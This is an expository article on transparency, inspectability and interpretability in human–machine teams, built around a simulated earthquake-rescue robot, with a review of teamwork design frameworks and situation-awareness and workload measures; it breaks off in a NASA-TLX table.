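# Interpretability and inspectability of processes in human–machine teams

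## Team processes, and what it means to make them open to inspection

A human–machine team is one or more people and one or more machines whose actions depend on each other in reaching a shared goal. That dependence distinguishes a team from a person using a tool. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses "interaction" for the looser arrangement in which a person communicates with a machine through an interface and can act as the decision-maker. In a team, the machine makes some decisions itself, and its partners have to plan around what it will do. Researchers study such teams in defence, health care and robotics, and more recently in office work, where an AI agent (a program that uses software tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks) works for the person who assigned the task.

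People in human–machine teams often cannot see how the machine arrived at a plan, and the machine often lacks information the person has. Whether opening their joint work to inspection solves these problems depends on what is opened and to whom.

### A rescue team and a patch of mud

An earthquake has struck a village. A person and a robot search the buildings for victims and bring them to a command post. Mud covers some of the paths and slows anyone who crosses it. The person knows this but the robot does not, so the robot plans a route through the mud and arrives late. If the person tells the robot about mud, it plans around mud from then on.

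The scenario is a simulation that van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025) built for experiments on learning, described in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*. The person, like the robot, lacks some information. For example, the robot can detect when another earthquake is coming and shelters in a doorway, but the person does not know at first why it has stopped there.

The two members are interdependent, which means one cannot act, or cannot act well, without the other. Carrying a severely wounded victim takes both of them, which the designers call a hard interdependency. Mud creates a soft interdependency, because the robot can reach the building alone but gets there sooner with the person's advice.

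The team's outcomes are the number of victims it saves and the time it takes. Its processes are what the members do together to achieve them: deciding who searches which street, asking for help with a stretcher, noticing that the robot has fallen behind, telling it why. *The Development and Construct Validity of a Team Processes Survey Measure* (Mathieu, Luciano and colleagues, 2020) quotes the standard definition from organisational psychology, which describes team processes as interdependent acts that turn inputs into outcomes. The framework behind that definition lists ten processes. Some, such as planning and setting goals, happen between periods of work. Others, such as monitoring progress, backing up a partner and coordinating, happen during the work. The rest concern conflict, motivation and mood, and are hard to apply to a robot. Learning is not listed as a separate process, though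 the framework does have teams review their earlier efforts before the next period of work. It needs to be added for teams with a machine that can change its rules.

A team's result can make its process look better or worse than it is. Suppose two teams each save six victims, one because its robot has learned about mud and the other because the victims happened to lie on dry ground. Their scores are equal, but the first team will do better on the next rainy day. A team can also do worse today because the person stopped to explain something that will help the team later. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) concludes that team performance as an end result gives an incomplete picture when both partners keep changing, and that researchers have to study the interactions that produced it.

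### Transparency, inspectability, interpretability, explanation

The terms for openness are used inconsistently. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies, acknowledges this and groups the concepts under "explainability". By contrast, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, assigns "what happened" to transparency, "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability. It is part of a framework now under revision. The US National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022) defines transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system", which combines much of what NIST separates. A finding that "transparency helps" can therefore mean different things, depending on the definition the researchers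 used.

*Transparency* is how far a machine shows its partners its state, reasons and intentions without being asked. *Inspectability* is how far a team member or an outsider can examine a process on demand and check it against evidence. *Interpretability* is how far a person can understand why a machine behaves as it does and predict what it will do. An *explanation* is a statement of reasons, usually given after the act, meant to improve someone else's understanding.

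The rescue robot can have almost any of these without the others. Suppose that at every step it logs its position, the type of ground, the cost of each route it considered and the time. The log contains all the evidence of the mud problem, since the robot takes longer on certain tiles than its planner assumed. Anyone may open the file, but it runs to thousands of lines and nobody on the team can make sense of it. The process is formally open to inspection but uninterpretable to the people who need it. Real AI agents produce logs like this. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, use "process transparency" for the degree to which an agent reveals its plans, actions, tool use and intermediate states. They cite earlier work in which even software developers found raw execution logs too wordy to diagnose faults from, and add that more detail can make an agent's behaviour harder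 to understand.

Even without the log, a person who has watched the robot go into mud four times can predict the fifth. The robot has become fairly interpretable to that person, but an investigator who arrives the next day has nothing to check. The prediction may also rest on a wrong reason. Someone who thinks the robot has a weak motor will predict the delay correctly but never think to tell the robot about the mud.

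A robot might draw its intended route on a person's screen and erase it on arrival. This makes the plan transparent but leaves no record to inspect afterwards. It is still useful because the person can object in time if the route crosses mud. The National Academies distinguish this real-time "display transparency" from explanation, which is retrospective. Their committee thinks people under time pressure will base their decisions mostly on the display, while explanations will mainly improve their understanding for future decisions.

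Explanations can be wrong. If asked about its route, the robot might answer that it chose the safest way, when its planner only counted tiles and has no measure of safety. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between models that their designers make understandable from the start and "post hoc" methods, which try to explain a finished black box from outside. Post hoc methods don't guarantee that the explanation matches the computation. People may believe the explanation anyway. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations raised trust even though they gave the receiver no meaningful new information.

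Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, contrast "inspective" methods, which open the black box, with understanding that a person builds up by talking with a model that keeps track of what the person knows. They concede that conversation may miss important behaviour and that inspection is better suited to high-stakes uses. They also address the objection that a conversation leaves no artefact for other people to examine and argue over, by proposing that the model write a summary at the end. Colleagues can read this summary, but they cannot use it to check the model's account, because it comes from the same model.

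### Mental models, awareness, workload and reliance

Openness is supposed to work by changing what team members know. A *mental model* is a person's picture of a task, a machine or a partner that they use to predict and decide. Kim and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and stress that a mental model need not be complete. For example, "The robot goes straight for the building, whatever the ground" is a usable one. According to *Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-learning* (van den Bosch, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2019), machines need a counterpart with information about the task, their own role and the roles of others, and must be able to express this information to their partners.

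A team has a *shared mental model* when its members' mental models are compatible enough for them to coordinate. Chen and colleagues divide it into a task model, which covers goals and procedures, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations. The members' models need not be identical. For example, the person doesn't need to know the robot's route-planning algorithm, but both must expect two carriers at the stretcher.

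*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. For example, a person sees a robot standing in a doorway, understands that it is sheltering, and expects the ground to shake. People can easily do the first without the other two.

*Workload* is the mental effort that a task demands of a person. Van den Bosch and colleagues designed the rescue simulation to keep workload moderate, because people under high workload tend to focus on their own task and stop attending to their partner. A display meant to teach the person about the robot therefore competes with the rescue for their attention.

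*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 empirical studies, calls the two failures over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). It distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude; a person may distrust a system and still have to depend on it. The robot in the village is right about earthquakes and wrong about routes. A person who always follows it will shelter in time but then walk into the mud, and a person who ignores it after that mistake will fail to shelter from the next earthquake.

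### Learning that someone can state and check

Learning is interpretable when someone can state its result and check it: what changed in a member's knowledge or rules, and why.

The human side of a team process is hard to inspect because people learn a good deal they never put into words. Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022) worked with an earlier version of the rescue task in *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*. They point out that learning from experience often stays tacit and works well enough without awareness. After a few missions, a person might send the robot only to the dry side of the village without noticing the habit. The habit helps, but it is hard to pass on to a colleague, and the person has no occasion to ask whether it still makes sense. Once the person can say "the robot does not allow for mud", anyone can test the claim by watching a single trip. Schoonderwoerd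 and colleagues expect such explicit knowledge to help partners keep up a successful way of working in other settings.

What the robot learns in the simulation is easy to inspect because its designers wrote the change in advance. The person's instruction switches the robot from planning routes through mud to planning around it. A robot that learns by trial and error changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action. Where that policy consists of numerical weights, the change is harder to inspect because a reader sees only numbers.

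In *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* (Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx, 2026), the robot keeps what it carries over from earlier teams outside its policy, as a "collaboration pattern" that describes a situation and the actions that human and robot take in it. In one example, paraphrased here, a brown rock is on top of the pile, the human stands still above the pile, and the robot picks up the rock and drops it on the right side of the field. A new partner can read this pattern before the mission, dispute it and change it.

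A readable rule can still be a bad one, and the round that example came from ended without a rescue. The choice of which pattern to hand on is also harder to understand than the pattern itself. The researchers had 209 patterns to choose from. They trained a neural network to represent them, sorted them into five clusters, picked the cluster that looked both successful and simple, and took the pattern nearest its centre. A partner can therefore easily see which pattern the robot has brought, but finding out why takes considerably more effort. For the mud rule, the explanation could be as short as a note that the person gave the instruction on the second mission, or that the robot timed three slow crossings.

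### From one mission to many months

*Co-learning* is a process in which people and machines, by working together, learn over time about the task, themselves and each other. Van Zoelen and colleagues place it between a faster and a slower kind of joint change. The examples in the last column apply their distinctions to the mud.

| Kind of change | Timespan | What lasts | In the rescue team |
|---|---|---|---|
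| Co-adaptation | Seconds to hours | Possibly nothing | The person waits at the corner because the robot is late again |
| Co-learning | Hours to weeks | New behaviour or knowledge, possibly in other settings too | The person teaches the robot about mud, and both plan around it the next day |
| Co-evolution | Weeks to years | Some habits for a while, though they may keep shifting | The person's habits and the robot's software go on changing in response to each other |

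By this criterion, an experiment that lasts one afternoon or less is a study of co-adaptation, regardless of its title. Van Zoelen and colleagues apply the criterion to their own study, which they present as a look at the first stage of co-learning.

In *co-evolution*, each side's adaptation changes what the other then learns from. If the person always steers the robot onto dry ground, the robot never crosses mud and never records the slow times it could have learned from. Suppose the manufacturer then installs a new route planner that handles mud well. The person's statement about the robot is no longer true, but it keeps causing detours until somebody checks it. The person may also leave, and the successor inherits a robot that has adapted to someone else. The National Academies expect accurate mental models to become harder to maintain as AI systems learn and change their capabilities,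 and see this as a reason for more openness. This difficulty is equally a reason to ask how long a team's findings from inspection stay true.

### What the evidence has to answer

Making a process open to inspection does not necessarily improve understanding, because a log can be available but unreadable. A useful test has to show what a display, record or readable rule lets people explain or predict that they otherwise could not. People's own feeling of having understood is weak evidence of such a gain.

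In the rescue experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues, participants came to know more and understand the robot better, but their teams did not perform any better. Knowing about the mud helps save victims only if somebody changes a route because of it, and only if the route was limiting the team's performance.

Openness has drawbacks. Reading takes time, and in the village nobody is searching while the person studies the robot's plan. The National Academies reviewed studies of workload and found mixed results. In some, information about a machine's uncertainty increased workload, while others found no increase with greater transparency. NIST warns of possible trade-offs between interpretability and both privacy and predictive accuracy. Openness can also mislead people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI's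 help. Seeing the separate assessments behind the AI's advice made them follow it more often but did not make its errors easier to spot.

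## What theories of teamwork say members must be able to see

Showing people how a machine works takes time and can mislead them, so designers need a basis for choosing what it shows. Some researchers start from what people do when they coordinate well, others from the dependencies in a particular task or the knowledge an operator needs to make a decision. Their proposals rest mostly on observed cases and earlier research with human teams. Researchers first offered these proposals as requirements to test, and simulator experiments have since measured benefits from at least one, a three-level model of what a machine should display.

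### Ten challenges for a machine team member

When ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, the automation can compensate for the lopsided lift without showing the crew that it is doing so. The crew may notice the trouble only when the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and then they take over late and unprepared. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, attribute such failures to automation not doing what people normally do for each other when they work together.

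People who coordinate agree, usually without saying so, to pursue the shared goal and to warn the others before dropping out. Klein and colleagues call this the Basic Compact. They also predict one another well enough to plan their own actions, and redirect one another when conditions change. All this depends on *common ground*, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the members share and repair when they find a fault.

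The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. A machine should keep to the compact, which includes signalling when it can no longer do its part (challenge 1). It needs an adequate model of its partners' intentions and difficulties (2). The machine and the people should be able to predict each other (3), and the people should be able to direct the machine (4). The machine has to make its status and intentions obvious (5) and interpret its partners' signals (6). When the situation changes, it has to negotiate over goals (7), using planning software that treats every plan as provisional (8). It should also help to direct its partners' attention (9) and limit the effort that coordination takes (10).

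Putting information on a shared screen is not enough to create common ground, because team members may still not know who has noticed it. The researchers observed an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure.

Klein and colleagues doubt that alarms, the usual remedy for inattention, are enough. An alarm with a fixed threshold tends to go off too early, so that the machine interrupts too often, or too late to be useful. Items on the list can also conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's way of working may become harder to predict, which may make the operator reluctant to adapt in return.

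### From dependence to display

The ten challenges don't specify what a particular robot should display. Two of the researchers behind the list, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, later helped develop a method for working this out. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes the method, which starts from the interdependence between team members and identifies what each dependency requires them to see and do.

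Johnson and colleagues draw the same distinction between hard and soft dependencies as the designers of the rescue simulation. A remark such as "It has started to rain" supports a soft dependency. They observe that good and great teams often differ in how well they manage soft dependencies.

Supporting a dependency between team members takes some combination of three properties. *Observability* means that members show the relevant parts of their status and knowledge, and that their partners can interpret what they see. *Predictability* means that members can rely on one another's actions when planning their own. *Directability* means that members can influence one another, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning. *How to Make Automated Systems Team Players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had already named observability and directability as the two characteristics designers must build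 in from the beginning.

The method begins with an ordinary task analysis. The designer lists the knowledge, skills and resources that each subtask requires, then names a possible performer and possible helpers and rates them separately. A performer may be able to do the subtask reliably, unreliably, only in part, or not at all. A helper may be necessary, may make the result more reliable or more efficient, or may be unable to help. The designer repeats this for other divisions of labour and chooses which to support.

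Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier robot by the engineer Terrence Fong, which could drive around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive over them. A person could help if they saw the obstacle (observability), the robot asked before going on (predictability), and the answer changed what the robot did (directability). Fong used a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

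The table below applies a simplified version of the method to the rescue team in van den Bosch and colleagues' simulation. The entries on timing and control are illustrative.

| Task | Who does it, and who helps | Who needs to see what | When | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a route to a building | The robot plans and the person advises (soft) | The person sees the route; the robot receives the location of the mud | Before the robot reaches the mud | The person marks the mud and the robot plans again |
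| Carry a severely wounded victim | Both carry (hard) | Each sees where the other is and whether the other is ready | Before the lift and until they set the victim down | Either can call a halt |
| Take cover from another earthquake | The person takes cover, sooner if the robot warns (soft) | The person sees that the robot has detected an earthquake | Before the shaking starts | The person breaks off and shelters |
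| Search the buildings | Either searches alone and reports progress (soft) | Each sees which buildings the other has finished | After each building | Either can choose another building |

The table omits the robot's scores for the routes it considered and rejected, because nobody's next action depends on them. Johnson and colleagues say that designers should aim for sufficient observability, predictability and directability rather than try to maximise them. Too much information can be as big a problem as too little. However, an investigator who wants to know the next day why the robot was late would need to see those rejected routes. The method identifies what team members need in order to act, so an outsider's needs have to be identified in another way.

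What members need to see also changes with the division of labour. If the person plans the route and the robot follows it, the person needs to know how fast the robot crosses each kind of ground. A display built for an earlier division of labour might not show this.

Help can create new dependencies too. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets around with a guide dog and so needs a way to tell the dog where to go. In the village, once the robot relies on the person's reports of mud, the person needs to know whether each report has arrived.

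The researchers used the method for the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Their team came first with 52 of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

One of the tasks was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The team first tried to automate the grasping and lifting by replaying a recorded sequence of movements. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not verify its grasp and the operator had no chance to. Showing the operator each step in advance helped, but any failure still meant abandoning the sequence and recording a new one. The team then let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In the five competition runs of this task, 8 of 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

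The result shows that a system built this way can perform very well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The winning team may also have had better engineers or a better walking algorithm, and it didn't also compete without the method. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. The history of the grasping script is more informative, because the same team changed one part of its system at a time and could see what each change fixed.

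### What it is doing, why, and what comes next

Klein and colleagues cite a classic finding that pilots of highly automated airliners sometimes wonder what the automation is doing, why it is doing that and what it will do next. The situation-awareness-based transparency model has a level of information for each question. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed the model at the US Army Research Laboratory from the engineer Mica Endsley's three-stage account of situation awareness, and presented it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014).

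Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considers. Level 3 covers its predictions, including the likelihood of success, and their uncertainty. For the robot in the doorway, a level 1 display might show that it is sheltering, a level 2 display that it has detected an approaching earthquake, and a level 3 display how soon it predicts the shaking will start and how uncertain that prediction is.

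Each stage in Endsley's account builds on the one before, but a display can leave a level out. Someone with seconds to take cover, for example, does not need the sensor reading. Chen, Procci and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome.

The mud example calls for level 2 instead. Level 1 would show a route, and level 3 would show an arrival time that is wrong because the robot ignores the ground. A person who saw only these might accept both. Level 2 would show that the robot had considered only distance, so the person could use what they know about the mud. Reasons are therefore most valuable when the person knows something relevant that the machine does not.

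Chen, Procci and colleagues want transparency to produce appropriate reliance, so a display that shows a machine is unreliable should lower people's trust in it. Their classification of operators' decisions also includes a case that the usual contrast between over-reliance and under-reliance leaves out, in which a person correctly rejects a bad proposal but replaces it with another bad one. For example, an operator might see that a robot's route is poor and send it down a blocked street. To prevent this, the display has to help people find a better plan as well as spot a poor one.

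The three levels describe what a person sees, so the controls for changing the machine's plan have to come from elsewhere in the design. Chen, Procci and colleagues do want interfaces that let operators modify a machine's assumptions. Coactive design makes the controls harder to overlook, because it derives them from the same dependency as the display. In simulator tests of the three-level model, the effects have varied with the information each display added.

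### Knowledge or interaction

Researchers who study human teams disagree about where a team's understanding lies. Shared mental model theory places it in what the members know. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas present a model of how compatible knowledge becomes awareness of a changing situation, and derive training strategies from it. A designer of a human–robot team who followed this theory would teach the person what the robot can sense, give the robot a description of the person's role, and brief both on the plan before the mission. To inspect the team, the designer would ask the person to predict the robot's behaviour, then check the prediction against the robot's rules.

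In *Interactive Team Cognition* (2013), the psychologist Nancy Cooke and colleagues regard team cognition as an activity rather than a property or a product. They hold that researchers should measure it at the level of the whole team, and that it is inseparable from its context. *Team Cognition as Interaction* contrasts this view with the traditional approach, which explains a team's decisions by what individual members know and how that knowledge is distributed among them.

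A designer who takes this view would pay more attention to who can reach whom, how quickly, and what happens when a channel fails. The view also changes training. *Training Adaptive Teams* (2010) recommends disrupting a team's coordination in a simulator to give the team experience of interacting that it can transfer to new situations. In a practice mission for the rescue team, a trainer might cut the radio link so that the members have to find another way to tell the robot where the mud is.

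An inspector will look for different faults depending on the theory they use. Suppose the person knows that the robot needs advice about mud, and the robot has a rule for asking. If the robot asks while the person is lifting a victim, the advice comes too late. A test of each member's knowledge would miss this problem, but a record of the messages and their times would show it. Now suppose the person guides the robot smoothly by saying "left" or "right" at every corner. The messages look excellent, but the robot has learned nothing about mud, and it will fail as soon as someone who does not know the village takes over.

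*Coordination in Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Teams* (2020) argues that measuring how similar members' knowledge is suits teams whose members have the same role, but is less suitable for mixed teams in changing environments. As a task becomes more complex, no individual can keep a complete picture of it, and success depends more on efficient interaction. Most human–machine teams are mixed in this sense.

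A human–machine team needs some knowledge that outlasts any one conversation. Klein and colleagues observe that skilled teams become predictable through long experience together, while bureaucracies with high turnover rely on explicit procedures. A person and a robot that work together every day may get by with habits and brief signals, but if their partners change every month, someone has to write down the purpose of those habits.

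### Transparency in both directions

The robot also needs information about the person. To choose a good moment to ask for help with a stretcher, it must estimate where the person is and what they are doing.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the three-level model to cover people and machines sharing their goals, reasoning and projections, and keeping each other informed about their parts in a shared task. The person has privileged access to the machine's decision process, while the machine can only supply information that may influence the person. In one of the paper's examples, a machine reports that its plan respects three constraints. The person knows that one no longer matters and tells the machine to ignore it. Without the report, the person might not have realised that the constraint was making the plan worse.

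In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues define two-way transparency as the ability of both people and AI agents to get the information they need about the team and its shared work, understand it and predict what will happen next. They add that the exchange continues outside the mission, for example when users report faults to the developers, who then change the next version of the machine.

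A machine can learn about a person from instructions, observed behaviour or physiological sensors, and any of these can mislead it. If a person tells a robot to "go round the church" to avoid the mud beside it, the robot may store a rule about the church and keep making the detour after the mud has dried. Giving the reason with the instruction would prevent this. The National Academies see promise in people explaining their goals and intentions to machines, but say that nobody has yet established the benefits. They also note that people have limited ability to inspect their own reasons and are not always willing to state them accurately.

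The person may in turn need to inspect the machine's model of them. A robot that classifies someone kneeling beside a victim as idle will interrupt at the wrong time. If it displays its estimate of what the person is doing, as one experimental military robot in the 2018 paper does for its squad, the person can notice the mistake. Building such a model requires data about the person, who may not want to be observed.

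In 2004 Klein and colleagues found few agents that could really understand their operators' signals, and they cited a view that people and machines will always differ in their ability to coordinate. Current language models can follow instructions in everyday words, which removes part of the difficulty, but that ability alone doesn't let a robot infer that its partner has gone quiet because they are lifting something heavy. Holder and colleagues note that far fewer studies have examined the flow of information from people to machines than from machines to people.

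### Machines that change as they learn

As a machine learns, its partner's mental model of it can become outdated. The National Academies therefore want displays that show what the machine is doing now and explanations of how its reasoning has changed. They did not settle when people should receive this information, because experts disagree.

Some argue for real-time displays because operators can no longer rely on what they learned about the machine in training. Others reply that people in demanding military operations have no attention to spare for evaluating an AI system, so the information belongs in training and planning beforehand or in the review afterwards. The committee recommended research to settle this for each kind of operation. The rescue table suggests that a single mission may need both approaches. A detected earthquake has to appear at once, but an account of what the robot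 has learned about the terrain can wait until the victims are safe.

The committee also identified a problem it calls change awareness. Suppliers can update a system remotely with little notice to its users, and a learning system can change without any update. The committee asked for research into quick ways to convey how and when a machine's behaviour has changed, perhaps by comparing it with what the person already understands. For example, if a new route planner can handle mud, a message that detours around mud are no longer necessary would be more useful than a complete description of the software.

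This approach assumes that somebody can describe the change. The committee thought that a deep causal explanation may not be possible for systems based on deep learning, and that the problem may reduce to deciding when using an unexplainable model is warranted.

### The case against opening more

Attention is the most immediate constraint. Chen, Procci and colleagues expect workload to rise as displays carry more information, although they think a machine can offset some of this by calculating outcomes for the operator. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* similarly argues that indiscriminate disclosure can add to pilots' workload. The usual response is to show only what the next decision requires.

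Designers cannot always tell in advance what team members will need to see. In the robotics competition, operators used a simplified virtual arm for 99% of their arm commands in the hose task. The remaining 1% required control of individual joints, and Johnson and colleagues report that without it they would have failed three of the five runs. When attention is limited, it is better to keep rarely needed detail off the main display but available on demand than to remove it.

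Visible reasoning can also persuade people without informing them. Drawing on a model by the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, the National Academies describe three ways an explanation can affect trust: it may make the listener feel safe, sound like an expert in the field, or reveal the reasoning behind a conclusion. Only the last gives the listener grounds for judging whether the conclusion is right, and it takes the most time and effort to follow. A robot that reports "route optimised for casualty access" sounds like a rescue professional but gives its partner no information about mud on the route. Defenders of transparency can answer that this is an argument against bad explanations. They then have to show that people who receive good explanations reject more of the machine's errors, because any of the three could raise reported trust.

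Readable policies may perform worse than unreadable ones. The National Academies attribute much of the recent improvement in AI to black-box techniques, and they treat the trade-off between performance and understandability as a subject for research. A readable policy that performs worse alone may still do better in a team, because a partner who understands it may be able to correct it. The grasping script shows how much correction can help, although it was a recorded sequence of movements and not a learned policy. Correction helps less when the unreadable policy seldom makes mistakes, or makes mistakes that no person would catch in time.

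The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the idea of machines as teammates. He argues that computers are too unlike people for human teamwork to be a good model, and that designers should build powerful tools that people control and remain responsible for. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, take nearly the opposite position. They draw on research on human teams and regard social elements as central to teams that include autonomous machines.

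Some proponents of teaming claim less for the idea than Shneiderman suggests. Klein and colleagues wrote that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into the kind of compact that people make. They thought machines might eventually be teammates, but only as a young child or a novice can be. A more recent review, *From Testbeds to High-Stakes Work*, finds that human–AI teams work better when they use the differences between people and machines than when they try to reproduce human teamwork. Shneiderman could accept this finding and still reject the word "team".

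The robot in the competition could be called a teammate or a tool. Its designers call it a teammate, but an operator directed it remotely through an interface that would suit a tool well. People who see machines as teammates and people who see them as tools would both want the operator to see what the robot is about to do and be able to stop it, so the case for observability and directability does not depend on which view is right. The two groups disagree more over whether a machine should model its operator or negotiate over goals, and over who is responsible for the result when it does.

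### When an inspection is worth its cost

Klein and colleagues' last challenge, controlling the cost of coordination, can be expressed as a simple calculation. Suppose the person is deciding whether to check the robot's route before the robot leaves. Let *p* be the chance that the route contains an error, *d* the chance that an inspection finds an existing error in time to correct it, *L* the loss that the correction avoids, and *c* the cost of inspecting.

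Without an inspection, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the person pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the inspection misses, so the expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The second figure is lower, and inspection pays, when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

In an illustrative case, the chance of an error is 0.1, finding it avoids a delay of 120 minutes, and inspection takes 5 minutes (*c*). If the person has to search a raw log and would find the error in four cases out of ten (*d* = 0.4), the expected saving is 4.8 minutes, which is less than the time inspection takes. If a map raises *d* to 0.8 for the same robot and route, the expected saving is 9.6 minutes, which is more than inspection takes. A clearer display may also reduce *c*, because people can read it faster.

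The more reliable a machine is, the less reason there is to check it. In the map example, inspection is no longer worthwhile once the chance of an error falls below about 5%. A software update can raise that chance without the person's knowledge, which is a reason to inspect more often after an update and less often once the new version has a track record.

The formula leaves out the harm an inspection can do. A person may change a route that was already correct. Suppose this happens to 5% of the correct routes and adds an hour's delay each time. The expected delay is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 60, or 2.7 minutes, and the net gain from inspecting with the map drops from 4.6 minutes to 1.9. But a person who discovers that the robot ignores mud can use that knowledge on later missions, so *L* should include the delays avoided on those missions too.

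*p* is often the hardest quantity to estimate, because a team that never inspects may not find out how often its machine is wrong. Minutes are also a poor unit when an error could lead to a victim's death. *L* is then so large that an inspection can be worthwhile even if it almost never reveals anything.

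## How team understanding and adaptation are measured

Whether an inspection is worthwhile depends on *d*, the chance that a person who looks finds an existing error in time. Researchers can estimate *d* only by testing people as they use the display, and they have dozens of instruments for doing so. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the measures in use and found no agreed benchmark. Two studies that both report better awareness may therefore have measured different things.

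### Freezing the mission to ask questions

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988, tests what a person knows at one moment in a task. The tester first has to find out what the operator needs to know. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes the usual method, a goal-directed task analysis. The tester interviews experts and lists the operator's goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires.

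The tester then runs a simulated mission, freezes it at an unpredictable moment and hides the screens. The person answers questions about all three levels of awareness, and the tester compares the answers with the simulator's record. In the rescue village, a perception question might be where the robot is, a comprehension question why it has stopped, and a projection question which building it will reach next. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* describes a version for air traffic controllers, who mark every aircraft on a map of the sector. For some projection questions, an experienced observer has to judge what a person with perfect knowledge would expect.

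Questions that measure understanding have to match the task. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) gave army aviators four cockpit-like tasks and scored each answer from 0 to 1. For one projection question, the aviators had to estimate how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. Those requests were part of the experiment, not the simulated flying, so a pilot could anticipate the tasks well and still answer badly. Reporting scores separately for each level of understanding also matters. In this study, comprehension scores were higher with the sparser display and projection scores were higher with the fuller one, which a single average would hide.

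SAGAT has the strongest evidence behind it. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 systematic reviews, reports that SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. This is good evidence that SAGAT is sensitive, provided the expected differences were real.

SAGAT freezes a task to test people's awareness, which is easy in a simulator but seldom possible in a real rescue. Some reviewers found that the freezes had no effect on performance, while others objected that a pause may change the awareness it is meant to test. SAGAT can also underrate the awareness of someone who doesn't remember the robot's position because the map always shows it.

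The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) deals with that last problem by leaving the displays on. The person accepts a question when ready, and the tester records how long a correct answer takes. But people tend to accept questions when they are less busy, and their scores correlate with workload. SPAM detected the expected differences in only 64% of studies.

### Self-rated awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to judge their own awareness after the task. Its ten-item form uses seven-point scales. Three items cover the demands of the situation, four the attention the person could supply, and three their understanding. In the Inclusive Interaction Lab's *Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, for example, one demand item asks whether the situation is stable or likely to change suddenly. The page *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*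 gives the formula:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose a rescuer's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply. The score is 15 − (12 − 18), or 21. If demand falls to 6 on a calmer day and the other two ratings stay the same, the score rises to 27, although the rescuer understands no more than before.

Critics say the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate their own awareness, largely measures workload. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies found no significant correlation between SART and probe scores. People who have just succeeded may also rate their awareness too highly. SART is attractive for field tests because it is cheap and interrupts nothing, but it cannot reveal that someone is confidently wrong, because people don't lower their ratings for things they don't know they missed.

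Better awareness doesn't guarantee better performance. Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual effects ran from −0.15 to 0.60. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association as moderate. Experimenters therefore have to measure performance as well as awareness to claim that a display helps a team.

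### Workload, trust and fluency

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is the most familiar workload questionnaire. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, usually from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare the six scales in all 15 possible pairs and choose which of the two contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it, divided by 15.

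| Scale | Illustrative rating | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
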